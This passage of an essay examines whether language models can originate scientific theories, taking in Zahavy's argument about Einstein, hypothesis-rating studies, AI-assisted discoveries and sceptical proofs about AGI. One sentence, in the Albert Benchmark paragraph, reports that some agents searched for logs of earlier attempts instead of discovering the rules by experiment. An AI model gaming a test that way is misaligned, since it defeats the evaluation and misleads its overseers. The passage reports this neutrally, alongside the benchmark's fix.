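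DeMillo and Lipton (2026) make this their main complaint about AI mathematics in *The Industrialization of Noise*. They have argued since 1979 that a theorem becomes part of mathematics only when people have read, criticised, generalised and absorbed its proof. They see hundreds of unread manuscripts as a kind of pollution that uses up mathematicians' limited attention. Similarly, 28 Fields medallists warned in an open letter after the Navier–Stokes result that AI companies could close off lines of inquiry without adding to anyone's understanding.

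They are right that a proof nobody understands is worth less to mathematics, but how well people understand a proof doesn't measure how much reasoning went into finding it. Understanding does matter for the highest degree of originality, which requires a concept that other people go on to use. The unit distance proof was short enough for experts to absorb within days, and they soon built on it. The Riemann proof will take longer. Alexander Levi reports in Kommersant's *Математика с ИИ ускорилась* that a researcher at Anthropic has cut the code to 300,000 lines, and that mathematicians have started a project on Tao's blog to turn it into a text that people can read.

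## Can language models originate scientific hypotheses and theories?

Mathematicians can settle a conjecture without observing the world. Physicists and biologists have to propose an explanation of how the world works and then test it by experiment, and no program like Lean can verify that the explanation is correct. One can therefore accept that language models have proved original theorems and still doubt that they could produce a scientific theory.

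### Einstein's jump

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues for this doubt in detail. He starts from a diagram that Albert Einstein drew in a letter to his friend Maurice Solovine. In the diagram, a scientist jumps from experience to axioms, deduces consequences from them, and compares those consequences with experience. Logic covers the deductions but does not lead from experience to the axioms.

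Zahavy then distinguishes three kinds of inference, following the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Deduction applies a known rule to a case, induction finds a rule that fits many cases, and abduction proposes an explanation for something surprising. Zahavy says LLMs can perform deduction and induction but are "structurally incapable" of the abductive jump that founds a theory. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he grants that they can pick the likeliest of several known explanations, as a doctor does with symptoms. But he says they cannot perform "manipulative abduction", in which someone acts on things, or imagines doing so, and arrives at an explanation that nobody has yet put into words.

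Zahavy's test case is general relativity, which Einstein completed in November 1915. Newton's theory of gravity was extremely accurate. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that a body's inertial mass, which resists acceleration, equals its gravitational mass, which gravity pulls on. The only known anomaly was a slow shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an unseen planet called Vulcan. Zahavy argues that a system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce, and might sooner have proposed an extra planet than the curvature of space.

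Einstein instead started from a thought he had in 1907, which he called the happiest of his life, that someone falling from a roof feels no gravity. In a related thought experiment, a physicist stands in a closed box that is accelerating through empty space. Everything the physicist lets go of seems to fall at the same rate, as on Earth. Einstein concluded that the physicist could not tell acceleration from gravity inside the box, which is the equivalence principle. Zahavy thinks Einstein reached it by simulating physical sensations, which an LLM cannot do because it has only text. Given the principle and Einstein's other assumptions, he says, a modern LLM could plausibly derive the rest of the theory. To help an AI reach such a principle itself, he proposes simulated worlds in which it can act, for example by cutting a lift's cable.

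### Was there nothing to explain?

Zahavy is right that few measurements gave physicists reason to want a new theory of gravity, but they had other reasons. Special relativity, which Einstein had published in 1905, implies that no influence travels faster than light, whereas Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance. Zahavy accepts that an AI searching the literature for contradictions could have noticed this kind of conflict. Physicists other than Einstein noticed it too, and by 1913 Gunnar Nordström had a rival theory that removed it but got Mercury's orbit wrong.

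Mercury also mattered more than Zahavy's argument implies. In December 1907 Einstein wrote to his friend Conrad Habicht that he hoped to explain the part of the shift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not, which was 43 seconds of arc per century. Zahavy himself recounts that an earlier draft of general relativity failed to explain the shift, which helped persuade Einstein to abandon that draft in 1915. A week before he finished the theory, he found that his new equations gave the right figure.

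The equality of inertial and gravitational mass was another clue. This fact is consistent with Newton's theory, but only as a coincidence. Einstein called it "uncommonly peculiar", and the equivalence principle explains it. Einstein therefore had the kind of surprising fact that abduction starts from, according to Peirce.

The point about prediction errors applies to a program fitted to the positions of the planets, which would have had little error left to reduce. But an LLM trained on the physics of 1907 would have learned from what physicists wrote, including Ernst Mach's objections to absolute space, and later training could reward it for removing contradictions.

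Zahavy's argument establishes that none of these clues indicated which axioms to change. That makes the jump very hard, as Einstein's years of wrong turns also suggest, but the argument does not show that one type of system can never make the jump.

### A body or a simulator

It is also not clear that the jump requires having a body, since the following argument needs only a published law and some algebra. Gravity pulls on an object with a force m_g·g, where m_g is its gravitational mass, so the object falls with acceleration (m_g/m_i)·g, where m_i is its inertial mass. In a box accelerating upwards at g, an object that the physicist releases stops accelerating, so the floor accelerates towards it at g whatever its mass. The two situations match for every object if m_g = m_i, which is what the experiments had found.

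Einstein's bolder step was to suppose that the match holds for all of physics, including light. A beam of light crossing the accelerating box curves relative to the floor, so gravity must bend light too. He couldn't have learned this from bodily sensation, because nobody can feel light bend. The derivation shows that there was a route to the idea without sensations, but it is easy with hindsight, so it doesn't show that an LLM trained on the texts of 1907 would have found it. Einstein said that words seemed to play no role in his thinking, but this is evidence of how he reached the idea and doesn't show that it had to be reached that way.

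Zahavy himself weakens the requirement for physical experience. He says that an abstract landscape could replace it in mathematics, and that a Neoplatonic belief in the centrality of the Sun guided Kepler. The newsletter The Ruffian gives the example of Michael Faraday, whose Christian belief in an orderly creation led him to expect unity among apparently separate forces. Such beliefs can be written down, and an LLM can be told to work from them. Zahavy also says that ARC puzzles already test the abductive leap. LLMs have nearly solved those puzzles since he wrote, so his case now depends on his claim about sensation.

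Zahavy thinks that LLMs can work out the consequences of a theory but cannot propose the theory itself. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, accept that LLMs seem capable of "weak" abduction, which means producing a plausible hypothesis without committing to it. But they think LLMs do not test their hypotheses against reality unless engineers add other components. If they are right, tools and experiments are a natural remedy.

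A simulator would help less than Zahavy hopes. In a simulator built on Newton's laws, bodies in the accelerating box fall equally fast, but the path of light depends on the rules programmed into it. A simulator that learned from video would have the same limitation, since gravity doesn't visibly bend light in everyday video. Either simulator could help a model notice that two situations look alike, but not find out whether the likeness extends to physics that the simulator leaves out. Einstein's imagination had this limitation too, which is why astronomers had to check his prediction. Besides, an LLM that can run code can already write its own simulations.

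Experimenting on an unfamiliar world is a different skill, and a simulator is a good way to test it. In the Albert Benchmark, which the British research agency ARIA (2026) described in June, a model investigates simulated worlds to discover their hidden rules. Each model gets three runs in each world, and its best run counts. In early runs, some agents looked for logs of previous attempts instead of working out the rules, so ARIA has to make sure that agents can get information only by experimenting.

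### Who invents the words

The sociologist of science Harry Collins, in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* (September 2026), argues that LLMs lack a community rather than a body. One of his examples is BACON, a program that was said in the 1980s to have rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion. BACON found the pattern in data that already fitted the laws, whereas Kepler had to decide what to look for and what counted as a result.

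Collins accepts that computers can make discoveries where the data are clean and everyone agrees on what exists, as in protein folding. In other areas, he says, scientists have to settle what counts as data, and they need new language for problems nobody foresaw. Language belongs to groups, and no individual controls how it develops. LLMs imitate members of a group very well by analysing what the group has written, but they don't take part in its work.

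*Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) discusses the example of a 2014 study in which gravitational-wave physicists explained how they had decided to ignore a paper from the fringe of their field. Someone relying only on the published literature might well have taken the paper seriously.

Collins does not require machines to be conscious and says perfect imitation would satisfy him, so evidence could count against his view. Examples would be specialists adopting a concept that a model had introduced for a problem they had not yet managed to describe, or a model reliably identifying the papers that specialists will ignore, before anyone has criticised them in print.

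The unit distance proof comes close to the first of these. The model came up with the idea and a mathematician later named it, so in this case the discovery came before the new language. Collins could reply that mathematics is one of the domains where everyone agrees on the rules.

His point about collecting data is also becoming less true. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* reports that Claude, at Yale, fires differently shaped laser pulses at a rubidium atom and records the results. It does a week's worth of human work in a night. People built the apparatus so that a computer controls every input and output, and this kind of work will probably stay within similarly narrow domains. John Sous, also at Yale, expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, but says it is "not clear yet" whether AI can run research from beginning to end.

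Collins's argument is strongest as an account of today's models, most of which have no access to the conversations in which scientists in a field decide what to accept. But a laboratory could let a model read its unpublished notes and take part in its meetings, and Collins would then need another reason to think that the model could not become a member of the field.

### What scientists make of the models' ideas

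Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, asked scientists to rate hypotheses that LLMs had proposed for the scientists' own research puzzles. The team collected 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, all posted after 2023, and used OpenAI's o3-mini to extract each preprint's scientific puzzle, background and hypotheses. They then gave only the puzzle and background to 26 LLMs, which proposed new hypotheses. Each author received five of these and rated their novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, as well as their own willingness to adopt them. The team received 25,139 usable sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists.

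The ideas got middling ratings in every field, with the lowest in social science. Models without a chain of thought proposed similar ideas, while reasoning models proposed more varied ones. Every model proposed fewer null hypotheses than the human authors did. A null hypothesis is the claim that there is no effect or relationship, for example that a drug does nothing.

Scientists also preferred ideas that resembled their own. An extra point for probability raised their willingness to adopt an idea by 0.31 points, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. So a model's ideas would gain more approval from being plausible than from being original.

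LLMs were poor judges of the ideas, and their ratings never correlated with the scientists' by more than 0.35. But when Bao's team trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the scientists' ratings, it could correctly pick which of two biology ideas an author had found more novel in 69 per cent of cases. As a rough comparison, two reviewers of the same pair of conference papers agree on which is better about 61 per cent of the time. Scientific taste, which people often say LLMs lack, is therefore at least partly learnable, though the model learned only current taste.

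The study's title claims more than its design can support. The study included no blind rating of human ideas alongside the models' ideas, so it cannot show that people's ideas are better. Bao and colleagues say they can draw no robust conclusion about how widely reasoning models' ideas range compared with people's. The comparison of null hypotheses is also uneven, because the human hypotheses came from finished papers, written by people who already knew their results. The models had to propose theirs without seeing any results, and people had already chosen the puzzle.

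The 26 models were also old, and all predated GPT-5. Nineteen were ordinary chat models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, five were reasoning models (o1, o3, o3-mini, o4-mini and DeepSeek R1), and two were "deep research" agents. None came from Anthropic.

Nobody tested the ideas, either, and an idea that reads well may fail in practice. Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang at Stanford measured how much this matters in research on language models. In 2024 they found that experts rated ideas from an LLM as more novel than ideas from other experts, without knowing the source of either. In 2025 they randomly assigned ideas of both kinds to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and writing a short paper about it. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

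The scores of the LLM's ideas fell more than those of the human experts' ideas on every measure. The LLM's ideas lost their earlier lead, and the experts' ideas scored higher on many measures. This is good evidence that judging ideas on paper overrates those from LLMs. It is much weaker evidence that the experts' ideas were better, because there were only 43 projects. The LLM tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also dates from 2024.

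### Discoveries made with a model's help

In June 2025, the RAND commentary *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* reported no example of an LLM making a conceptual discovery like August Kekulé's realisation that benzene molecules are rings. By then, models had proposed hypotheses that laboratory experiments supported, but people had chosen the questions.

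The best-known case in biology is from February 2025. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years working out how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Before publishing the answer, they gave the question and some background to Google's AI co-scientist, a system of several LLM agents. Its top hypothesis, that the DNA uses tails from different viruses to get into new hosts, matched what they had found. The team had done all the experiments, and one of the team's earlier papers, which the system could read, contained part of the answer.

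In May 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported a case in which researchers did not already have the answer. People asked its LLM-based system, Robin, to find a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin searched the literature, proposed a mechanism to target, suggested drugs and analysed the results, while people did the laboratory work. Robin identified ripasudil, an existing glaucoma treatment, which had the intended effect on cells in a dish. Nobody had yet shown that it helps patients with dry macular degeneration. Matching a known drug to another disease is a new combination of existing knowledge, much like the less ambitious mathematical results.

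The gluon result of February 2026 went further, because the model found something that specialists had looked for without success. Gluons carry the strong nuclear force, and physicists use amplitudes to calculate how likely a particular collision is. Physicists had long assumed that one class of gluon amplitudes is zero in the simplest approximation. Alfredo Guevara, Andrew Strominger and others showed that these amplitudes are not zero when the particles' motions line up in a special way.

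Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) sets out who did what. The physicists chose the problem and the special case, building on earlier work by Edward Witten and others. They calculated the amplitudes for small numbers of gluons by hand, but the resulting expressions quickly became enormous. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified the expressions, spotted a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons. An internal OpenAI model then derived the same formula and proved it in about 12 hours. The physicists spent a week checking the solution and writing it up, according to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026).

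Alex Lupsasca, a co-author who works for OpenAI, called the result the first significant discovery in theoretical physics by an AI. Anthropic, a competitor, says the model recognised a pattern, which it distinguishes from knowing where to look. Both descriptions fit the facts. Strominger said his team might have found the trick the next day, or never. The formula was new and non-trivial, so the model did some original reasoning, but it worked within a theory that people had built and on a question they had asked.

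In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) sort discoveries in physics into new solutions, new equations or laws, and new mathematical frameworks such as calculus. They class LLMs' formulas for amplitudes as new equations. Their table has only a question mark for AI discoveries of new frameworks. They think AI developers have concentrated on accurate prediction, which works best where data are plentiful, while new frameworks have often come from fields where data were scarce or misunderstood.

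Choosing the question is still a weakness in later cases. Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, used Claude to look for other sciences where one kind of exact calculation would be useful. Claude found connections to ecology, population genetics and about a dozen other fields. But NDTV Profit's *If Claude Can Do The Technical Work, What Should Scientists Learn?* reports that ecologists thought Claude's first precise model unremarkable until a specialist reframed the question.

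### Models that have never heard of Einstein

A direct test of Zahavy's claim would be to train a model only on texts from before a discovery and ask it to make the discovery. Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld (2025) proposed this as a test of superintelligence in *The Einstein Test*. In a later version, developed with two more co-authors, a committee picks a breakthrough and assembles what people knew before it. Experts act as the model's research assistants, supplying the results of any experiment that was feasible at the time. The model passes if its theory is equivalent to or better than the historical one. Demis Hassabis has suggested a version in which a model trained on texts up to 1911 has to come up with general relativity.

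Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has tried something similar on a small scale. According to AI Productivity, he trained a model with 3.3 billion parameters on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900, and then on about 2,600 physics texts from the same period. He then gave it the observations that had led physicists to quantum theory and relativity. At one point it concluded that light must consist of disconnected parts, which is roughly what Einstein proposed in 1905. But Mentat reports that it also explained particles "in terms of steam engines and rivers".

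This failure is weak evidence about LLMs in general. By the usual formula, Hla's training took about 4 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly 1/46,000 of the estimate for GPT-4. A larger model called talkie has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, but its training still took only about a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) showed the model examples of computer programs, which did not exist in 1930. The model could write only one-line programs or make small changes to the examples.

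Old text is also scarce and often badly scanned. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions achieved only 30 per cent of the performance of models trained with the same amount of computation on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT but still far behind the models of 2026.

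Einstein had read far less than 22 billion tokens, but this again shows only that LLMs learn inefficiently, not that they cannot perform abduction.

A success would also be hard to interpret, because later knowledge leaks into the training text through wrong dates, modern introductions and footnotes. Despite filtering, talkie can still produce information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. The training data for the standard version of Hla's model included some text from after 1900, according to the model card for a cleaner version, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*. Later stages of training can also introduce modern influences. Levine and colleagues used Claude to judge talkie's answers, and they acknowledge that this makes its behaviour slightly modern.

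*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a way to detect leakage by asking a model about 2,344 dated historical events and checking whether its answers contain information about any that happened after its cutoff. This can expose a leak but cannot rule one out, since a model may have absorbed a hint about relativity without being able to name any later event.

Removing everything written after a certain date also removes some knowledge of the years just before it. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of classical Chinese, found that the model's knowledge faded gradually, starting before its 1840 cutoff. The court chronicles in its training data end in 1820, because officials did not compile those of the next reign until 1856. A model with a 1905 cutoff might similarly have the weakest knowledge of the most recent physics, which it would need most.

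*AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, avoids the shortage of old text by using modern models. It rewrites landmark discoveries as puzzles without the technical terms. This makes it harder for a model to repeat a memorised answer, but the model may still recognise the discovery. Whoever writes the puzzle also knows which facts turned out to matter, and so may give away part of the solution.

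Open problems avoid leakage because nobody has written down the answer. On 25 November 2026, the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page paper proposing an approach to quantum gravity, the theory that would combine quantum mechanics with general relativity. He had worked on it extensively with GPT-6 Astra, using about 400 million tokens, according to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026). The theory covers only empty space and is meant to give finite answers where the usual calculations give infinities, and to reproduce Einstein's equations at low energies. Reactions were mixed. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed to problems the AI had introduced, and Peter Woit called the paper a publicity stunt.

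Even if a theory of this kind were flawless, physicists would have to wait for evidence. General relativity explained Mercury's orbit, but astronomers had already measured that. As Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) explains, physicists also wanted a prediction of something new, and less than four years later the eclipse of 1919 let astronomers test one by checking how far the Sun bends starlight. For quantum gravity, physicists already have several candidate theories and no experimental result that favours one of them, so a correct theory from a model could go unrecognised for much longer.

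## Do the arguments against language models apply to every other algorithm too?

If any other kind of program produced a correct theory of quantum gravity, we would have to wait just as long for evidence as if a language model had produced it. Several well-known objections to language models also describe a difficulty that every rival would share. Such an objection may be sound, but it gives no reason to prefer another method. A critic who recommends one must also argue that some other feasible algorithm can have what LLMs are said to lack.

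### What the comparative premise requires

To support the premise, a sceptic has to name a property that LLMs lack and explain why general intelligence needs it. The sceptic must then show that another algorithm has the property and give a reason to think it could run at a realistic cost.

A puzzle about strings of bits shows what a successful argument would look like. Someone secretly picks some of the positions in a string of 100 bits. For each example, the learner sees a string and is told whether the number of 1s in the secret positions is odd or even. It must then predict the answer for new strings. According to *The subset parity learning problem*, networks that learn by the usual small adjustments cannot solve such problems in a reasonable time. A guess with just one position wrong gives the right answer only half the time, so the network gets no sign that it is close. But Gaussian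 elimination, a standard method for solving simultaneous equations, solves the puzzle almost instantly, because each example is an equation and slightly more than 100 of them usually determine every secret position.

Here another algorithm clearly has an ability that networks trained in the usual way lack, and it takes little compute to run. But this doesn't show that general intelligence needs the ability. People cannot spot the secret positions by looking at examples either, and an LLM that can run code can write the elimination program. General intelligence plainly does need original reasoning, by contrast, but people who say LLMs lack it seldom show that another algorithm has it.

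It would be unfair to demand all this of every sceptic. An engineer can show that a bridge will fall without designing a better one. Likewise, a sceptic could show that LLMs will never reach AGI and still not know what would. Sceptics need to compare LLMs with other methods only to support the further claim that another method can succeed.

An argument that no algorithm can have general intelligence may still be correct, but if the same argument also rules out brains, at least one of its steps must be wrong, because people have general intelligence.

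### Only arithmetic, only statistics

The objection that LLMs only multiply and add numbers applies to every other program that runs on the same chips, including any learned world model. It is an old objection. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) quotes Ada Lovelace's 1843 remark that Charles Babbage's planned computer had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". Her reason, that it could do only what people knew how to order it to do, would apply equally to any computer. Such arguments would also dismiss the brain as only chemistry, even though a description of the parts does not tell us what the whole can do.

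"Only statistics" can refer more specifically to n-gram models, which predict the next word by counting which words followed the previous few in their training text. An n-gram model that looks back a fixed distance cannot add whole numbers of arbitrary length, because a carry may depend on digits further back. An LLM that writes out its working does not have this limit. If "statistics" means learning from how often things occur together, the objection applies to every method that learns from data, and also to infants, who at eight months can pick out words in a stream of speech from how often one syllable follows another.

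Guerzhoy sorts sceptical arguments by the kind of limit they invoke and finds that a surprising number are about learnability. He interprets these, including Yann LeCun's argument about world models, as claims that a neural network could represent what intelligence needs, but an LLM could not learn it from a feasible amount of data. Such an argument could at least favour another approach over LLMs, because what is too hard to learn from text might be easier to learn from video.

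### Finite data and free lunches

Another objection is that no finite set of examples can prepare a system for everything it will meet. Nautilus' *Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI* describes long-tailed events, which are extremely rare individually but matter a great deal together. Suppose there are a million kinds of mishap on the road, and each happens to a driver on one day in ten million, so that some mishap happens on about one day in ten. A system with data from a million days of driving will have seen fewer than a tenth of these kinds, so it will still meet a new kind on about 9 per cent of days.

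The long tail of rare events is a good argument against relying on memorised cases. But nobody drives for a million days, and people cope with most new mishaps by applying what they know about roads, weather and other drivers. If finite experience made general intelligence impossible, people would not have it. Coping with rare events depends on how well a learner generalises from the examples it has, and the long tail does not show that LLMs must generalise worse than other algorithms.

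The no-free-lunch theorem seems to make the objection mathematical. Suppose a learner has to label objects "yes" or "no" using three features, each either present or absent. There are eight possible objects and 2⁸ = 256 ways to label them. After the learner has seen the labels of six objects, four of these ways remain possible, because each of the other two objects could be "yes" or "no". Whatever the learner predicts for those two, it gets one right on average across those four possibilities. More generally, David Wolpert proved in 1996 that all learning methods do equally well on examples they have not seen when performance is averaged over every possible pattern.

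The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists this theorem and a similar one for optimisation, along with exceptions for continuous problems and for some kinds of competition among candidate solutions. In *Creative blocks*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one reader used the theorem to argue that creativity must rely on search and has no short cut.

But the average gives worlds with no regularity the same weight as worlds like ours. In practice, a learner does well if its inductive bias, the set of assumptions built into it, suits the problems it meets. A network designed for images, for instance, may assume that an edge looks much the same wherever it appears. Brains have biases too, and under the theorem they score the same on average as a coin toss. A sceptic could argue that an LLM's biases suit the real world badly and that a rival's suit it better, but the theorem supports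 neither claim.

### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, present what they regard as a proof that nobody can feasibly build human-like AI by learning from data. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes from a perfect record of situations and what people do in them. She may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than a given length, such that

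Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

Here s is a situation described in n bits, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ contains those that a person might show in s. The fraction is the chance that a random behaviour would be human-like, and ε(n) is a small margin that may shrink as situations become more complex, though not too quickly. So the program only has to be slightly better than random, and her method doesn't have to work every time.

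The proof relies on a problem that Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 to be NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving it would yield fast methods for many other problems thought to have none. In Hirahara's problem, someone receives examples labelled 0 or 1 and must decide which of two things is true, given a promise that one of them is. Either a short, efficient program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. If Dr Ingenia had a fast method, one could give it these examples and test the resulting program on new ones. If that program did noticeably better than chance, a perfect program would have to exist. Her method would therefore solve Hirahara's problem quickly too, which most complexity theorists think is impossible.

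Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will at best be a "decoy" that resembles a human mind only in undemanding tests. Since Dr Ingenia may use any method, their proof would rule out learned world models as well as LLMs. This is not a problem for their position, because they do not recommend another method. They want cognitive scientists to stop trying to build minds and use computation to analyse theories of the mind instead.

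The trouble is that the proof changes what the examples are, as Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. Dr Ingenia's task starts with examples of human behaviour. To solve Hirahara's problem, her method has to work on any examples that a fast program can generate, including ones that look nothing like human behaviour. A method could succeed on examples of human behaviour and fail on others.

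Nothing in the mathematics is specific to people, so the same proof would also "show" that no program can learn to tell bright images from dark ones, a trivial task. The proof establishes only that every fast learning method fails on some patterns, such as the output of a good cryptographic code. Computer scientists have known this since the 1980s. Concluding that human behaviour is such a pattern is like calling one particular logic puzzle hard because some puzzles of that type are hard.

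Guerzhoy also considers ways to repair the proof. People can carry out complicated algorithms, so perhaps some human behaviour is as hard to learn as a code. But people usually need pen and paper for this, and if the record includes what they write down, each step may be easy to learn. A general repair would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has. It would also have to allow for learners whose inductive bias happens to suit people. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved human behaviour infeasible to learn, not that he has shown it to be feasible.

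Existing models also seem to pass the test that van Rooij and colleagues say they fail. GPT-4's loss of about 0.91 on OpenAI's code means that it typically gave the actual next token a probability of about 40 per cent, whereas a random choice from its vocabulary would be right about once in 100,000 times. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that their theorem concerns how quickly the difficulty grows, and that writing code is a small part of human behaviour. But they also say that no existing system captures human behaviour even approximately, which is hard to reconcile with GPT-4's result.

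The proof might also rule out brains. In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy argues that if no physical process could feasibly produce human-level language, then either the standard assumptions of complexity theory are wrong or people exist through an astronomically unlikely accident. A reasonable reply is that evolution did not have to match a target set in advance. It produced some form of intelligence, which happened to be ours, while Dr Ingenia has to reproduce that particular one. But if this reply is right, the proof does not rule out AGI as defined here, because a machine could do every intellectual task that people can without behaving like a person.

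### Logic without training data

Dong, Jamnik and Liò (2026) argue in *Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning* that no system that learns from data can achieve a narrower ability, symbolic-level logical reasoning. They study syllogisms, such as "all A are B; all B are C; therefore all A are C". Of the 256 forms, 24 are valid. To reason at the symbolic level, a system must recognise every valid form and construct a counterexample to every invalid one, even when the inputs are unlike its training data.

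Part of their argument concerns how a language model chooses words. The premises "all A are B" and "all B are C" imply both "all A are C" and "some A are C". The model's probabilities for the next word must add up to one, so the model cannot give both "all" and "some" a probability of 100 per cent. But the probability that a model will write a word is not its estimate that the resulting statement is true. If asked separately whether each conclusion is valid, the model can answer "yes" both times with near certainty.

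Dong and colleagues also argue that training a network to go directly from premises to conclusions gives it conflicting goals. Recognising an object often requires filling in hidden parts, while logic forbids adding anything to the premises. Their example is Euler Net, a network that reads premises from pictures of overlapping circles. It scored 99.8 per cent on its usual test but 56 per cent on randomly drawn circles. Nineteen more rounds of training on its own mistakes raised the second score to 97.8 per cent. It still sometimes treated half a circle as a whole one, and they say that training on each new kind of odd picture only creates other kinds.

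GPT-5 did much better. Dong and colleagues gave it all 256 forms in four wordings, and it judged between 98 and 100 per cent of them correctly. When they also required a correct explanation, its scores fell to between 90 and 93 per cent. With long random strings in place of words, it judged every form correctly but explained 25 of them wrongly. They argue that GPT-5 cannot improve further because learning stops once accuracy reaches 100 per cent. That would be true of a system trained only on these judgements, but a company could also reward correct explanations in training.

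People would fail this standard too. They see broken shapes as complete, and they are more willing to accept a syllogism if they already believe its conclusion. Logicians do better because they have learned from teachers, textbooks and practice. So if learning from data could never produce reliable logic, logicians' skill would have to be entirely innate.

Unlike most sceptics, Dong and colleagues offer a rival algorithm that has the ability in question. Their sphere neural networks represent each term as a sphere and search for an arrangement in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. If no arrangement works, the syllogism is valid. The method needs no training data and satisfies the comparative premise for syllogisms. But this is little progress towards AGI, because syllogisms are easy for conventional programs. A Venn diagram of a syllogism's three terms has seven regions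 inside its circles, each either empty or occupied, so a short program can check all 128 possibilities. An LLM can write that program, just as it can use Lean to check much harder reasoning. Dong and colleagues give no reason to think that their method extends to the other abilities that general intelligence requires.

### Thinkers who rule out every program

Some philosophers and scientists think that no program can do what minds do. They do not need to claim that language models are more limited than other programs, so pointing out that their arguments also apply to world models would not be an objection.

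J. R. Lucas (in 1961) and Roger Penrose (from 1989) based such an argument on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. For any program that proves only true statements of arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a true statement that the program cannot prove. Lucas and Penrose say that a human mathematician can see that each such statement is true, so the mathematician's mind cannot be any of these programs.

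The usual reply is that the mathematician knows the statement is true only if she knows that the program never makes a mistake, which nobody could check for a program as complicated as a mind. *Paradigms for computation* quotes Penrose's conclusion that mathematicians do not use a "knowably sound" procedure. They could still use an unsound procedure, or a sound one that they cannot prove sound. Penrose exempts brains from his argument because he thinks they depend on physical processes that no ordinary computer can reproduce, but nobody has found such a process in the brain.

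In his Chinese room argument of 1980, John Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following rules for answering Chinese questions with Chinese symbols. The man's answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of them, and Searle concludes that following a program is not enough for understanding. Searle thought that brains understand because of their biological powers, and that another machine with the same powers could too. He may be right about understanding, but because he assumes the answers are already that good, we can't use his argument to predict whether LLMs will reach AGI in the sense used here.

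In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that nobody will be able to program AGI. Human intelligence, they say, is a capacity of a complex system, the brain and body interacting with their surroundings, and mathematics cannot model such systems accurately enough to reproduce their behaviour. This argument would rule out every algorithm but not brains, which don't have to model themselves.

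The argument's weak point is the assumption that AGI requires an accurate model of a human being. Nobody can predict what a particular mathematician will say on a given day, but a machine can prove a theorem without making that prediction. Landgrebe and Smith would need to show that the tasks an AGI must do require such a model. That is most plausible for long conversations and other work that depends on how people react, but people do such work without accurate models of one another.

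The physicist David Deutsch reaches the opposite conclusion about machines in general but is just as sceptical about current AI. He argues that AGI must be possible, because the laws of physics allow a universal computer to simulate any physical object, including a brain. *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* quotes him as saying that this claim about simulation was a guess until he proved it in the 1980s with the quantum theory of computation. He adds that the field had made no progress towards AGI in six decades. *Knowledge creation and its risks*, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's summary of one of his talks, lists among his points that AGI is inevitable but very hard, and that progress in AI is not progress in AGI.

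Deutsch thus has a reason to believe that some program would achieve AGI, but he does not claim to know which. His reason does not favor other algorithms over LLMs, because if such a program exists, an LLM with external memory could in principle run it.

To exclude LLMs, he needs his other argument, which is about creativity. The introduction to *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch, 2019) explains that he follows the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that scientific theories are bold conjectures, which evidence can test but cannot supply. On this view, a system that only extracts patterns from data will never produce a theory. But LLM-based systems in mathematics now propose many answers and discard those that fail a test, which is close to what Popper described.

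Deutsch makes a better point in a passage quoted in *Creative blocks*, where he says that what distinguishes human brains cannot be specified the way other attributes of programs can. If nobody can write a test for creativity, nobody can directly reward a model for it. But the same is true of any other method that trains a system towards a fixed goal. Evolution also produced creative people without a test for creativity, by favouring organisms that left more offspring.

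### Trying every program

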